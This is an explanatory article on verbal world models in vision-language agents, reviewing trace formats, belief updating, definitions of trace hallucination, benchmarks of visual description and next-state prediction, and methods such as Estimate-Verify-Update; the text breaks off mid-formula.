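# Verbal world models in vision-language agents: whether the reasoning tracks what the agent observes

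## What is a verbal world model, and what counts as a hallucination in it?

A vision-language agent is an AI system that takes in images and text and acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a puzzle game, a web page, a simulated house or a robot's workbench. At each step, the agent receives an observation, usually a picture, and writes text that ends in an action. A program carries out the action, and the environment returns a new observation. The text before the action is the agent's reasoning trace, or simply its trace, also called a chain of thought.

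In AI research, a world model is whatever an agent uses to represent its surroundings and predict how they will change. Some agents must write in their reasoning trace, before each action, what the scene is now (the state description) and what it will be after they act (the next-state prediction). Together, these make up a verbal world model. Its appeal is that anyone can read it, but it may be wrong about the scene, and it may also be a poor guide to why the agent acted as it did.

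### The trace format

A common format comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, a framework for training such agents. It divides the agent's output into four fields. One of their test environments is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player on a grid pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them. Their version has a six-by-six grid and one box, and allows up to three moves a turn. The instructions to the agent include a sample turn:

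| Field | What it holds | Sample turn, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | State description | The box is below the player; the target is below the box |
| Reasoning | The plan | Go down, then push the box down to the target |
| Prediction | Next-state prediction | The player will be above the box; box and target will coincide |
| Answer | The moves to execute | Down, Down |

The game receives only the answer. The other fields can affect the board only by influencing the agent's choice of moves, which they may do a great deal or not at all.

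Even in this clean sample, a true description can leave out details that determine the right moves. "Below" is accurate whether the player is next to the box or one empty cell away from it. If there is one empty cell between them and the target is just beyond the box, Down, Down is exactly right. If the player is already next to the box, the first move solves the puzzle, and a second would push the box past the target unless a wall or the end of the game prevents it.

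Wang and colleagues also print a model's reply to these instructions. It places the box to the right of the player and the target to the left of the box, predicts that the player will push the box to the target, and answers Up, Down, Left. The reply is fluent and puts every sentence in the correct field, but a reader can tell without seeing the board that the prediction cannot follow from the description and the moves. To push the box left, the player must stand on its right, and none of the three moves goes right.

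*Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a slight variation on earlier agents. The model first condenses the current observation and the history into a textual belief, then rehearses a candidate action and imagines its result, and finally chooses an action. The final action may differ from the rehearsed one, so the agent may have predicted the result of an action it doesn't take.

A text model can also make predictions outside the agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a text generator that replaces the environment: it takes the history and an agent's action and produces the next observation, such as the output of a terminal command. A verbal world model, by contrast, is part of the agent's own trace, and the format doesn't require the agent to act on it. Both share the weaknesses of prediction in words, which the survey *World Models* (2026) lists as hallucination, trouble with precise numbers,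 and errors that compound as a model predicts further ahead.

### States, observations and beliefs

The usual mathematical description of an agent that cannot see everything is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components:

- S, the set of possible states of the world;
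- A, the set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The process is "partially observable" because the agent receives only the observation o and has to infer the true state s from it.

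What it should work back to is a belief, written b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in any state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief forward by considering each state the world might have been in and how likely the action was to lead from there to s′. The factor O then weights the result by how well s′ explains the new observation, and the division rescales the numbers so that they add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a belief computed this way contains everything in the agent's past that bears on the present state, so the agent could forget the rest without losing anything relevant.

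The verbal world model has roughly the same structure. *What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same trace format, treats the next-state prediction as a prior, meaning the agent's expectation before the next observation arrives. The new state description should then combine that expectation with the new observation, but the format does not enforce this. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the agent writes a new state description each turn without carrying over the previous turn's prediction. It also normally describes only one state, whereas the formula requires a probability for each possible state.

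A small example shows what that difference costs. A household robot wants a mug that is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the living room. It looks in the kitchen, where it would notice the mug 80% of the time if the mug were there, and sees nothing. The mug does not move, so the transition term drops out and only the weighing remains:

| Room | Belief before | Chance of seeing nothing | Product | Belief after |
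|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Living room | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5/6 |

Now suppose the trace contains only the sentence "the mug is in the living room", which would read the same if the robot had seen the mug there. If the robot then searches the living room, again with an 80% chance of noticing the mug if it is there, and again finds nothing, the correct belief returns to one half for each room, because 5/6 × 0.2 equals 1/6 × 1. The kitchen is worth searching again. But a robot that relied on its sentence alone would have set the kitchen's probability to zero, and no number of failed searches of the living room would raise it, because zero times anything is zero.

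The bare sentence can also mislead the robot about where to look first. A second look in the kitchen would find the mug with probability 1/6 × 0.8, or 2/15, while a look in the living room would find it with probability 2/3, which is five times as likely. But if the living room is up two flights of stairs and takes more than five times the effort to check, the robot does better on average to check the kitchen again first. Kaelbling and colleagues note more generally that the single most probable state is sometimes a good enough basis for action, but that a lost agent may need to ask for directions or read a map, and to do so it must take account of how uncertain it is.

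The agent may still have the numbers even if its trace leaves them out. The earlier pictures and text usually remain in the model's input, and Li and colleagues suggest that the network's internal state may track something like a belief whether or not the trace states it. The trace can also express some of the uncertainty outside the prediction field. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example from a simulated customer-service task, where the model considers several replies the user might give and then writes down one of them as the next state. Someone who read only that prediction would think the model was more certain than its reasoning showed.

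### Two senses of "partial"

An agent's observation can miss part of the true state because something is out of view, such as a mug in another room. Even when something is in view, the agent must infer it from pixels and may do so badly. Discussions of visual agents often don't distinguish between these two problems. For example, Stanford AI Lab, in its account of VAGEN, blames such agents' poor performance on "partial and noisy visual observations", which covers both.

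Wang and colleagues justify using the partially observable framework mainly on the grounds that the agent cannot see everything at once. In their navigation task, the agent has a first-person camera inside a simulated house and must turn and walk around to find its target. In their Sokoban task, however, the image shows the whole board, so a model that read it perfectly would assign all its probability to a single state. A model that misplaces the box has failed to extract information that the image contains.

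The distinction bears on how harshly to judge a false sentence. In Sokoban, any false statement about where things are now contradicts the picture in front of the agent. In the house, a false statement about the next room may contradict nothing the agent has seen. The remedies differ as well: exploration and memory help with what is out of view, and neither helps a model that misreads a complete picture. (The 80% in the mug example hides both. The robot may miss a mug behind the kettle, or one in plain sight.)

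*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) treats a sentence and an image as views of the same underlying state, with different emphases. It describes two basic functions of a world model, which are to reconstruct the full structure from partial views and to simulate what comes next. A state description attempts the reconstruction, and a next-state prediction attempts the simulation.

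### Accuracy, support and faithfulness

A trace can be wrong in at least three ways. It can be inaccurate, meaning that it doesn't match the true state. It can be unsupported, meaning that the observations so far don't justify what the agent wrote, whether or not it is true. It can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the process that produced the action.

A statement can be false even when the agent's observations support it, and true when they don't. After failing to find the mug in the kitchen, the robot predicts that it will see the mug when it enters the living room. The chance of that is 5/6 × 0.8, or two in three, so this is the best yes-or-no prediction it can make, but it will still be wrong one time in three. Another robot, which has looked nowhere, writes that the mug is beside the kettle, where it happens to be. A grader who checks only the true state will pass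 this guess and will fail the first robot's prediction whenever it turns out wrong, even though only the first robot had evidence.

FrozenLake is a game about crossing a grid of ice without falling into holes. Wang and colleagues told their agents in the instructions that the tiles were slippery and that a player might slide sideways, but they had switched slipping off. An agent that predicted a risk of sliding on its first move would have been wrong about the game, even though the instructions gave it good reason to expect that risk.

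In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that the word "hallucination" means little until one specifies a reference world that determines what is true, a view that determines what the model has access to, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. They also cite an older distinction from summarisation research between statements that contradict the source and statements that may well be true but that the source cannot confirm.

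It makes sense to judge a reasoning trace by what the agent could have known, so a reasoning hallucination is a statement in the trace about the environment that the agent's observations contradict or do not support. Unlike Liu and colleagues' definition, this one counts the lucky guess about the kettle as a hallucination although it is true, and excludes the careful prediction about the living room even if it proves false. The robot's observations fully support "The mug is probably in the living room" wherever the mug turns out to be, but without "probably" the robot would be claiming more than it knows. Liu and colleagues likewise insist that an evaluator must not treat a hedged claim as an unhedged one.

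This definition relies on support, which is harder to measure than accuracy. The true state can be read directly from a simulator, but measuring support requires working out the ideal belief given the observations. That is easy for one mug and two rooms and hard for a furnished house, so accuracy often has to serve as a substitute. It is a good substitute for state descriptions in a fully visible game such as Sokoban, where the image shows everything about the present board.

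Faithfulness is independent of both. An agent might describe the board correctly, plan correctly and move correctly, and yet have made the same moves with the description deleted. Its trace would inform a reader about the board and not about the agent. Conversely, an agent may misread the board, write the misreading down and act on it. That trace is inaccurate but faithful, and for anyone supervising the agent it is the more useful of the two, because it shows where the mistake came from. (Researchers on summarisation use "faithful" for agreement with a source document, which is closer to support.)

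### Four ways for a trace to fail

A wrong description misstates the present scene. Liu and colleagues give the example of a web agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent writes that it will now click the Submit button, basing its description on the instruction instead of the page.

A wrong prediction misstates the result of an action. Li and colleagues give an example from Sokoban in which the agent wrongly predicted that the box and the target would end up in the same row. The agent may have reasoned correctly from a false description or misapplied the game's rules to a true one, and the prediction alone is not enough to tell which.

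An outdated belief was reasonable when the agent formed it, but a later observation contradicts it. For example, a robot sees a mug in the kitchen, later sees it in the living room, and still writes that it is in the kitchen. A grader who scores each turn in isolation will record a wrong description but miss the cause, because identifying an outdated belief requires comparing at least two observations.

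Last, the action may contradict the trace, as in the reply that answered Up, Down, Left. Liu and colleagues call a bad choice made from correct beliefs a planning error, not a hallucination. A contradiction between trace and action is evidence that the text did not guide the action, though the agent could also have made a mistake in carrying out the plan. Agreement does not prove that the text guided the action, since an agent can write a plausible explanation for a move it would have made anyway.

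Some recent tests try to separate these failures. *World Models in Words* (2026) has models answer questions about physical scenes by giving an initial state, a change, a resulting state and an answer. It then checks separately whether the state fits the scene, whether the change is consistent and whether the answer fits the trace. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark to Liu and colleagues' definition, tests models on perception, memory and causes in worlds whose full state the testers know. In one printed example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini passed the memory question but failed the perception and causal questions, each naming a false cause for what had happened. The later GPT-5.5 answered all three correctly. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a single "hallucination" score would have hidden which questions each model failed.

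### How such agents learn

Many of these agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In a vision-language agent, the policy is the model itself, and its output includes every word of the trace as well as the final move. Training aims to maximize expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. In the version of Sokoban used by Wang and colleagues, the agent earns 10 points for solving the puzzle and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and loses 0.1 for each step that leaves the puzzle unsolved. It is difficult to work out which parts of a long episode earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Stanford AI Lab divides it into two questions: which turns decided the outcome, and which tokens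 (words or pieces of words) mattered within a turn. A training method that answers them badly can reinforce a false description merely because it came before a winning move. In this Sokoban setup, the agent also earns half a point each turn for putting its output in the required fields, but this doesn't prevent the problem because the agent earns it whether or not the sentences in those fields are true.

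## How often do models describe and predict visual states correctly?

A format reward depends on whether the fields are filled, so checking whether the sentences in them are true requires a separate comparison with a known scene. *World Models in Words*, by Emmanuelle Bourigault of the University of Oxford, attempts this comparison most directly. Its models answer physics questions about pictures rather than taking actions, but they have to write nearly the same things as a game-playing agent.

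### The typed trace and its checker

Each model receives an image I and a question, and returns a trace with fixed fields:

τ = (s₀, Δs, s₁, r, a)

The initial state s₀ lists the objects, relations, forces and quantities that the question needs. Δs gives the change and the physical rule behind it, s₁ is the resulting state, r is an optional short derivation, and a is the answer. For a block on a frictionless slope, s₀ would place the block on the slope, Δs would give an acceleration of g sin θ down the slope, and s₁ would have the block moving faster.

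A program checks these fields in order. It first checks that the required fields are present, and stops if any are missing. In s₀ it looks for forces acting on objects the model never listed, contradictory relations (a block both touching a surface and separated from it), and impossible quantities such as a temperature below absolute zero. Where the program has the correct values, the model's numbers must be within 1% of them. It then checks whether the acceleration agrees with the net force, whether s₁ changes in the direction predicted in Δs, and whether the model has swapped before and after. Last, it compares the answer with the trace. It can abstain when a question doesn't specify enough, for instance about friction. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's text) can serve as a second checker, and a combined version flags anything that either checker flags.

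The central measure is hidden inconsistency:

hidden inconsistency = correct answers with an invalid trace ÷ all correct answers

Two further measures locate the failure by handing the model part of the answer key. With A for the accuracy of the final answer and a star for a field that comes from the key, they are

visual-state gap = A(s₀* → a) − A(I → s₀ → a)

transition gap = A(s₀*, Δs* → a) − A(s₀* → Δs → a)

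The visual-state gap is the drop in a model's performance when it has to read the state from the image, and the transition gap is the drop when it has to work out the change itself.

### Results for seven models

| Model | Correct answers | Valid initial state | Valid transition | Hidden inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 81% | 68% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 77% | 61% | 24% |
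| GPT-4o | 63% | 68% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 65% | 47% | 33% |
| InternVL3-78B | 58% | 63% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 55% | 38% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 46% | 30% | 42% |

Out of every 100 questions, Opus 4.7 answered 76 correctly and gave a valid trace for about 62 of those 76. The smallest model gave both a correct answer and a valid trace on about 24.

Every model's transitions failed more often than its initial states, by 13 to 19 points. That alone doesn't show that prediction is the weaker skill, because a wrong description can spoil the prediction that follows it. When Bourigault sorted the invalid traces by the first check they failed, 28% had failed first on the transition, while 49% had failed first on the state, a relation or a force, which mostly belong to the description. The gains from giving models the correct state or the correct change are better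 evidence that prediction is weaker. GPT-4o gained 2 points when given the correct state and 19 when given the correct change. The gains were 8 and 20 points for GPT-4o-mini, and 16 and 30 for the small Qwen model, so these models would have had trouble predicting even from a correct description.

### Why did the correct state hurt the strongest models?

Giving the two best models the correct state lowered their scores, by 9 points for Opus 4.7 and 7 for GPT-5.5. Adding the correct change lowered Opus's score by another 13 points and barely changed GPT-5.5's. Bourigault suggests that strong models have learned to compensate for their own misreadings through internal consistency checks, and that a state in a format other than their own disrupts this compensation.

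A difference between the prompts may be a simpler cause. Normally the model writes out the whole trace, including the derivation. According to the appendix, the model in the correct-state condition is given the state and asked for the answer, but not for the steps in between (the main text instead says that the model still predicts the change). In a separate test, Opus scored 73.2% when it wrote a trace and 31.4% when asked for only the answer. If the correct-state prompt also led Opus to skip writing the steps, its score of about 67% should be compared with 31.4%, which would suggest that the correct state helps a lot.

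Chance may explain some of the rest. The closed models answered 194 questions per condition, so an accuracy near 76% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of up to nine. The losses of 7 and 9 points could therefore be noise, though the loss of 13 is less likely to be. The paper reports margins of at most 2.5 points, which would require more than 1,100 questions.

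None of the reported experiments directly tests for internal compensation. A good test would give the model the correct state and still have it write out the rest. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) reports a related result from an image task given to five leading models. Visual annotations alone barely changed accuracy, but combining them with instructions to inspect, judge and then decide raised it above 87% for four of the five. Correct information about a scene seems to help a model little unless the model has a procedure for using it.

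### How far to trust the checker

Two annotators with some physics training labelled 400 traces without seeing the checker's verdicts. Agreement between them was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After settling their disagreements, the annotators confirmed 84% of the errors the checker flagged, and the checker caught 78% of the errors they found. It did worst on units and scale, where it caught 64% of errors.

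Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. On the traces of the four closed models, the rules alone produced 120 error labels, and the rules with a judge model produced 813. The four models answered 194 questions each, which makes 776 traces, so if every failed trace got a label, the rules failed at most 15% of them. Yet the main results count 46% of those models' transitions as not valid. The rules also rely largely on keywords. They count "upward" and "accelerates" as signs of a positive direction and "downward" as a sign of a negative one, although a falling ball accelerates downward.

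The combined checker has the opposite problem. The four models answered 79.1% of the questions on the controlled diagrams correctly, but only 36.3% of their traces passed the checker. Even if every valid trace had led to a correct answer, more than half of the correct answers would have had invalid traces, yet the main table lists hidden inconsistency for these models at 18% to 35%. The paper does not reconcile these figures, so the range of 18% to 42% is best read as one checker's estimate. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because the order by trace validity largely held on questions from existing science and video benchmarks.

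### Selecting and training for valid traces

Models often produce a better trace than their first. When Bourigault sampled eight traces per question and kept the one with the highest checker score, the share of valid traces rose by 3 to 7 points, and most of the gain came from the first four samples. Telling a model what was wrong and letting it revise once added 2 to 4 points. Some of the gain from selection is automatic, because the score used to pick the trace draws on the same checks later used to grade it.

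Preference training, which makes a model more likely to write the better of two outputs, had a larger effect. The worse trace in each pair was a copy of the valid one with a single deliberate error, such as a reversed force or a swapped before and after, so that fluency would not distinguish them. After training on 1,920 such pairs, the small Qwen model's hidden inconsistency fell from 42% to 25%, and its answer accuracy rose from 42% to 44%. The share of questions with both a correct answer and a valid trace rose from about 24% to 33%.

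When errors were planted by changing one field, the trained model preferred the valid trace in 84% of pairs if that kind of error had appeared in training and 79% if it had not. With errors that models had made on their own, which tend to be messier, it preferred the valid trace in 71% of pairs.

The study used templates to create 200 scenarios across 17 types of problem, such as pendulums, circuits and lenses, and took further questions from existing benchmarks. A model answers each question once, so it never has to describe a scene changed by its own last action or detect that its previous prediction was wrong.

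### Seeing a scene and predicting the next one

Tests that don't grade traces also support the finding that prediction is harder than description. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, June 2025) introduced WM-ABench, which divides world modelling into perception and prediction and tests 23 abilities in six simulators. The researchers made wrong options for prediction questions by changing either the scene or the action and keeping the other the same, so that the wrong pictures looked very much like the right one. Qwen2-VL had the best averages in the main comparison, with 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction, but people did far better on both.

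Models' abilities are much more uneven than the averages suggest. In one simulator, Qwen2-VL correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time, but its accuracy for pushing an object was close to chance. In another simulator, its accuracy for dropping was 59.2%. Models also tended to judge that blue objects were moving faster than green ones. Newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on several static tasks, such as comparing sizes, but still had difficulty combining several views of a scene.

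Gao and colleagues also checked whether bad predictions came from bad perception, by keeping only the cases in which each of four models had perceived the starting state correctly. Accuracy at predicting collisions, slides and drops changed by between −1 and +4 points. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) reports a similar separation between perception and reasoning. It paired each of 200 questions with a control question about something the model needed to see in the same frames. Six of seven models answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the controls correctly, which was 32.5 to 50.5 points better than they did on the main questions. The smallest model scored about 40% on both, possibly because it had not seen what it needed.

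The gap between models and people is much larger on longer sequences. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ENACT*, made 8,972 puzzles from recordings taken by the camera of a simulated robot doing household jobs. In the forward task, the model sees the current view and an ordered list of actions, and has to put the shuffled later views in order. In the inverse task, it sees the views in order and has to sort the shuffled actions. The scores below are based on adjacent steps that fit together, so a partly correct order earns partial credit.

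| Views in the sequence | GPT-5, forward | GPT-5, inverse | People, forward | People, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.6% | 86.3% | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| 6 | 64.2% | 68.8% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 46.9% | 55.3% | 95.1% | 96.3% |

Nearly all models did worse on the forward task, which is the closer of the two to next-state prediction. With eight or more views, many models almost never got a whole sequence right. More realistic rendering made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors came from difficulty following the changes rather than from the simulator's appearance.

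The team also classified GPT-5's errors. In the forward task, 43.9% were "hallucinations", or changes that hadn't happened, and 37.1% were omissions. They take this to suggest that models rely on expectations learned from text instead of on the images. The inference is weak because the team derived the errors from the order the model chose, not from anything it wrote. A misplaced action adds a change that didn't happen at that step and omits the one that did. In the inverse task, where the model can only rearrange the actions it has, each kind made up 41.8% of errors, as expected if misplaced actions produce both.

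*EXPLORE-Bench* (2026) found a different pattern when it graded predictions of first-person scenes by their objects, attributes and relations. People scored 61.6 on short sequences and 51.5 on long ones, while GPT-5.2-Chat scored 48.7 and 46.9. The gap narrowed on long sequences because people's scores fell by 10.1 points and the model's by only 1.8. Producing a future scene is harder for people too than sorting pictures of one, because the pictures already show them the answer.

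A prediction can be true but leave out what matters, like the word "below" in the Sokoban sample. "They will collide", for example, doesn't say where either object will come to rest. *DynaPix* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of detail by having models watch the start of a simulated scene and choose the exact future frame from four pictures. When the question asked for the moment just after a collision, the best model that writes its answers chose correctly 65.1% of the time. When it asked for the state one or two seconds later, the best score was 27.3%, and guessing would give 25%. A grader who accepted "they will collide" would have missed this problem. A small sample of people got 83.3% of the timed questions right. The result may not carry over to the strongest systems, because all the models were open and some of the failures were answers that the scoring program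 could not read.

### Perception in late 2026

Current models interpret images much more accurately than the ones in most of these studies. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and families of four closely related prompts. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

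Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The 73% is a share of the errors rather than an error rate, and it depends partly on how many of the prompts were visual. The researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once, so the exam overstates how often models fail on easy pictures in general.

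Consistency matters more for an agent than for a model answering one question. If an agent described each new picture correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete twenty turns without a false description only 54% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in difficult scenes, so some runs would be flawless and others much worse.

How much difficulty models still have depends heavily on who chooses the test images. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 16% of 2,876 perception items in all three runs, though that count predates the addition of GPT-6 Astra. *HumanVQA* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Of 518 items that at least 85% of people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of eleven strong models. All eleven models also correctly answered 18 items that at most half of people got right. On Humanity's Sixth Sense,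 a harder test of intuitive visual reasoning, Scale Labs lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4% and GPT-6 Astra second with 53.6%.

### High scores and false theories

The largest recent gains have been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Within months, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on the two setups in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted that month in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports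 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

These scores may not be evidence about vision. ARC Prize does not specify whether Astra received pictures or grids of numbers, but Astra's notes refer to colours as 8, 10 and 14 and to the game's controls by exact coordinates such as (49,18), which suggests grids. If so, Astra had to work out what the objects were and how they behaved, but did not have to locate them in an image.

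The notes themselves look like a very good verbal world model. One entry records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and that it is facing west. Plans of any length would hardly work if such entries were often wrong, but ARC Prize did not score them against the true state. Nor were they all that Astra had to go on in its best runs. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. (It handles long conversations differently as well, so the hidden reasoning may not explain the whole difference in scores.)

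A game score is an unreliable measure of how accurately a model describes the game, because a model can make good moves without a true account of the game, and a true account doesn't guarantee good moves. For the earlier analysis, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution, and people checked the findings. In one game, Opus 4.7 had correctly noticed by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan and scored zero.

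In another game, Opus made the opposite kind of mistake. It cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was forgiving enough for its moves to work anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

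## Why do agents keep beliefs that a new observation contradicts?

An agent looking for a knife in a simulated household goes to a countertop, and the environment reports a knife there. The agent then writes "I still need to find a knife" and starts searching again. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce observational neglect, in which an agent receives an observation but reasons as if it had not. The paper attributes this to belief inertia, meaning that the agent keeps an earlier belief after an observation contradicts it.

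The study tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation with tasks such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. It calls neglect of observations the predominant failure mode in unsuccessful runs, and reports it both in agents that were only prompted and in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Neglect did not necessarily cause all those failures, because an agent can overlook something and then fail for another reason.

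Agents also fail to act on evidence in tasks other than household games. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of them answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it.

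### Asking the agent what it believes

To learn what an agent believes when it overlooks something, *Seeing Isn't Believing* interrupts it with a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compares the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. The difference between the scores equals the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so it measures both which answer the model favors and how confident it is.

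Some questions invite a yes whatever the facts are. To correct for this, the researchers ask the same question with no history at all and subtract the result:

belief value = (yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it)

They reverse the sign when the true answer is no, so a positive value always means a correct belief and a negative value a wrong one.

The correction can make a belief count as wrong even when the model would still answer yes. For example, if a question about the knife gives a difference of 1 with the history and 2.5 without it, the belief value is −1.5. Comparisons over time don't have this problem, because the correction subtracts the same number each time the same question is asked, and that number cancels in the difference between two measurements.

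In a check on 100 cases, the probe's answer matched 96% of the agent's next thoughts that implied a no and 92% of those that implied a yes. The probe is therefore a good guide to the trace, but its answers come from prompting the model, not from examining its internal activations.

### Before and after the observation

The team collected 100 cases of neglect from two kinds of ALFWorld agent, one trained to imitate expert runs and one trained by reinforcement learning. They measured the relevant belief at three moments, and both kinds of agent followed the same pattern:

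| Moment | Belief value |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Near zero |
| After the action, before its result | Strongly wrong |
| After the observation | Slightly higher, but still wrong |

These agents were not clinging to a long-held view. They had no firm view until they acted, and then they formed an expectation about the result. Such an expectation may be reasonable: most places in a house don't contain the knife, and most attempts to pick something up succeed. The error lies in the next step. In log-odds, the ideal belief update is a sum:

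new log-odds = old log-odds + log(chance of the observation if yes ÷ chance of the observation if no)

If the agent receives a plain statement from the environment that a knife is on the countertop, the last term should be very large, because that statement would almost never appear if there were no knife. It should outweigh any expectation short of certainty. But the measured beliefs barely changed, and this finding doesn't depend on the correction for question bias.

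The beliefs were almost guaranteed to still be wrong at the third moment, because the researchers had picked cases where the agent's next thought ignored the observation, and the probe's reading nearly always matches the next thought. This selection does not explain why the belief was neutral before the action and wrong straight after it, so that change is the more informative result.

A long history does not explain most of these cases. When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the observation, 95% of the cases still showed inertia. Fading attention to an image cannot be the cause either, since ALFWorld gave these agents no images.

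### Supplying the true state

The team next added a description of the true state to the end of the agent's history. The probed beliefs became correct, and both kinds of agent completed markedly more tasks. The researchers conclude that the failure to update beliefs was the main bottleneck and that the agents could reason well enough once they had the right belief.

The second conclusion is safer, because a correct description would not have helped agents that were unable to plan. The first is less certain. The description of the true state may have included facts that the agents had never observed, and it restated the relevant fact as a settled conclusion just before the agent had to act. The improvement could have come from the extra facts, the repetition, or a corrected belief. Repeating only the neglected observation in the same place would separate these explanations. If that helped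 as much as the full description, the agents would have needed a reminder and no new information.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how agents handle images, because it used only text to separate reasoning from perception. An agent that ignores a knife in a photograph may never have recognized it, an explanation that is ruled out when the agent is given the words "a knife".

### Estimate, verify, update

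The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent write out its belief every turn and check it:

1. Estimate: write what the last action should have led to.
2. Verify: compare that expectation with the observation, and note whether they agree.
3. Update: write a new belief that takes the comparison into account.

The agent then plans and acts from the updated belief. In the knife example, it might write that it expected an empty countertop but sees a knife there, so it now knows where a knife is. VAGEN's format has no such check, and the new method did better than a VAGEN-style variant in the team's comparison.

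The table gives success rates on tasks in unfamiliar settings. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Agent | ALFWorld, without → with | ScienceWorld, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to act without reasoning | 42.3% → 47.6% | 46.0% → 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason every turn | 47.6% → 49.8% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by imitation | 50.7% → 56.7% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
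| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The large prompted model gained an average of 3.3 points across all the tests, and the small trained models gained an average of 10.4. The large model gained least, between 0.7 and 3.1 points, when it already reasoned every turn. On the familiar ALFWorld tasks, 0.7 points is one more success in 140.

More reasoning alone doesn't seem to account for the gains. When told to reflect several times, DeepSeek used 153 reasoning tokens and succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 138 tokens and 49.8% with the new method. The difference in success rates is small for a test of this size.

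Shortening the history may explain more of Estimate-Verify-Update's gain over ordinary reinforcement learning than the checking steps do. An agent using the method carries forward a compact belief instead of its full record of observations. MEM1, an earlier method that summarizes the history without the checking steps, scored 67.1% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 64.9% on unfamiliar ones. Estimate-Verify-Update scored 70.9% and 70.8%, and the ordinary reinforcement learning agent scored 49.7% and 52.8%. If all three had the same base model and training, summarizing alone would produce about four-fifths of the gain on familiar tasks and two-thirds on unfamiliar ones.

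There is also a problem with the estimate itself. Wang and colleagues describe it as a prediction that the agent makes before it processes the new observation. Their formula reads

Eₜ ~ π(· | Bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

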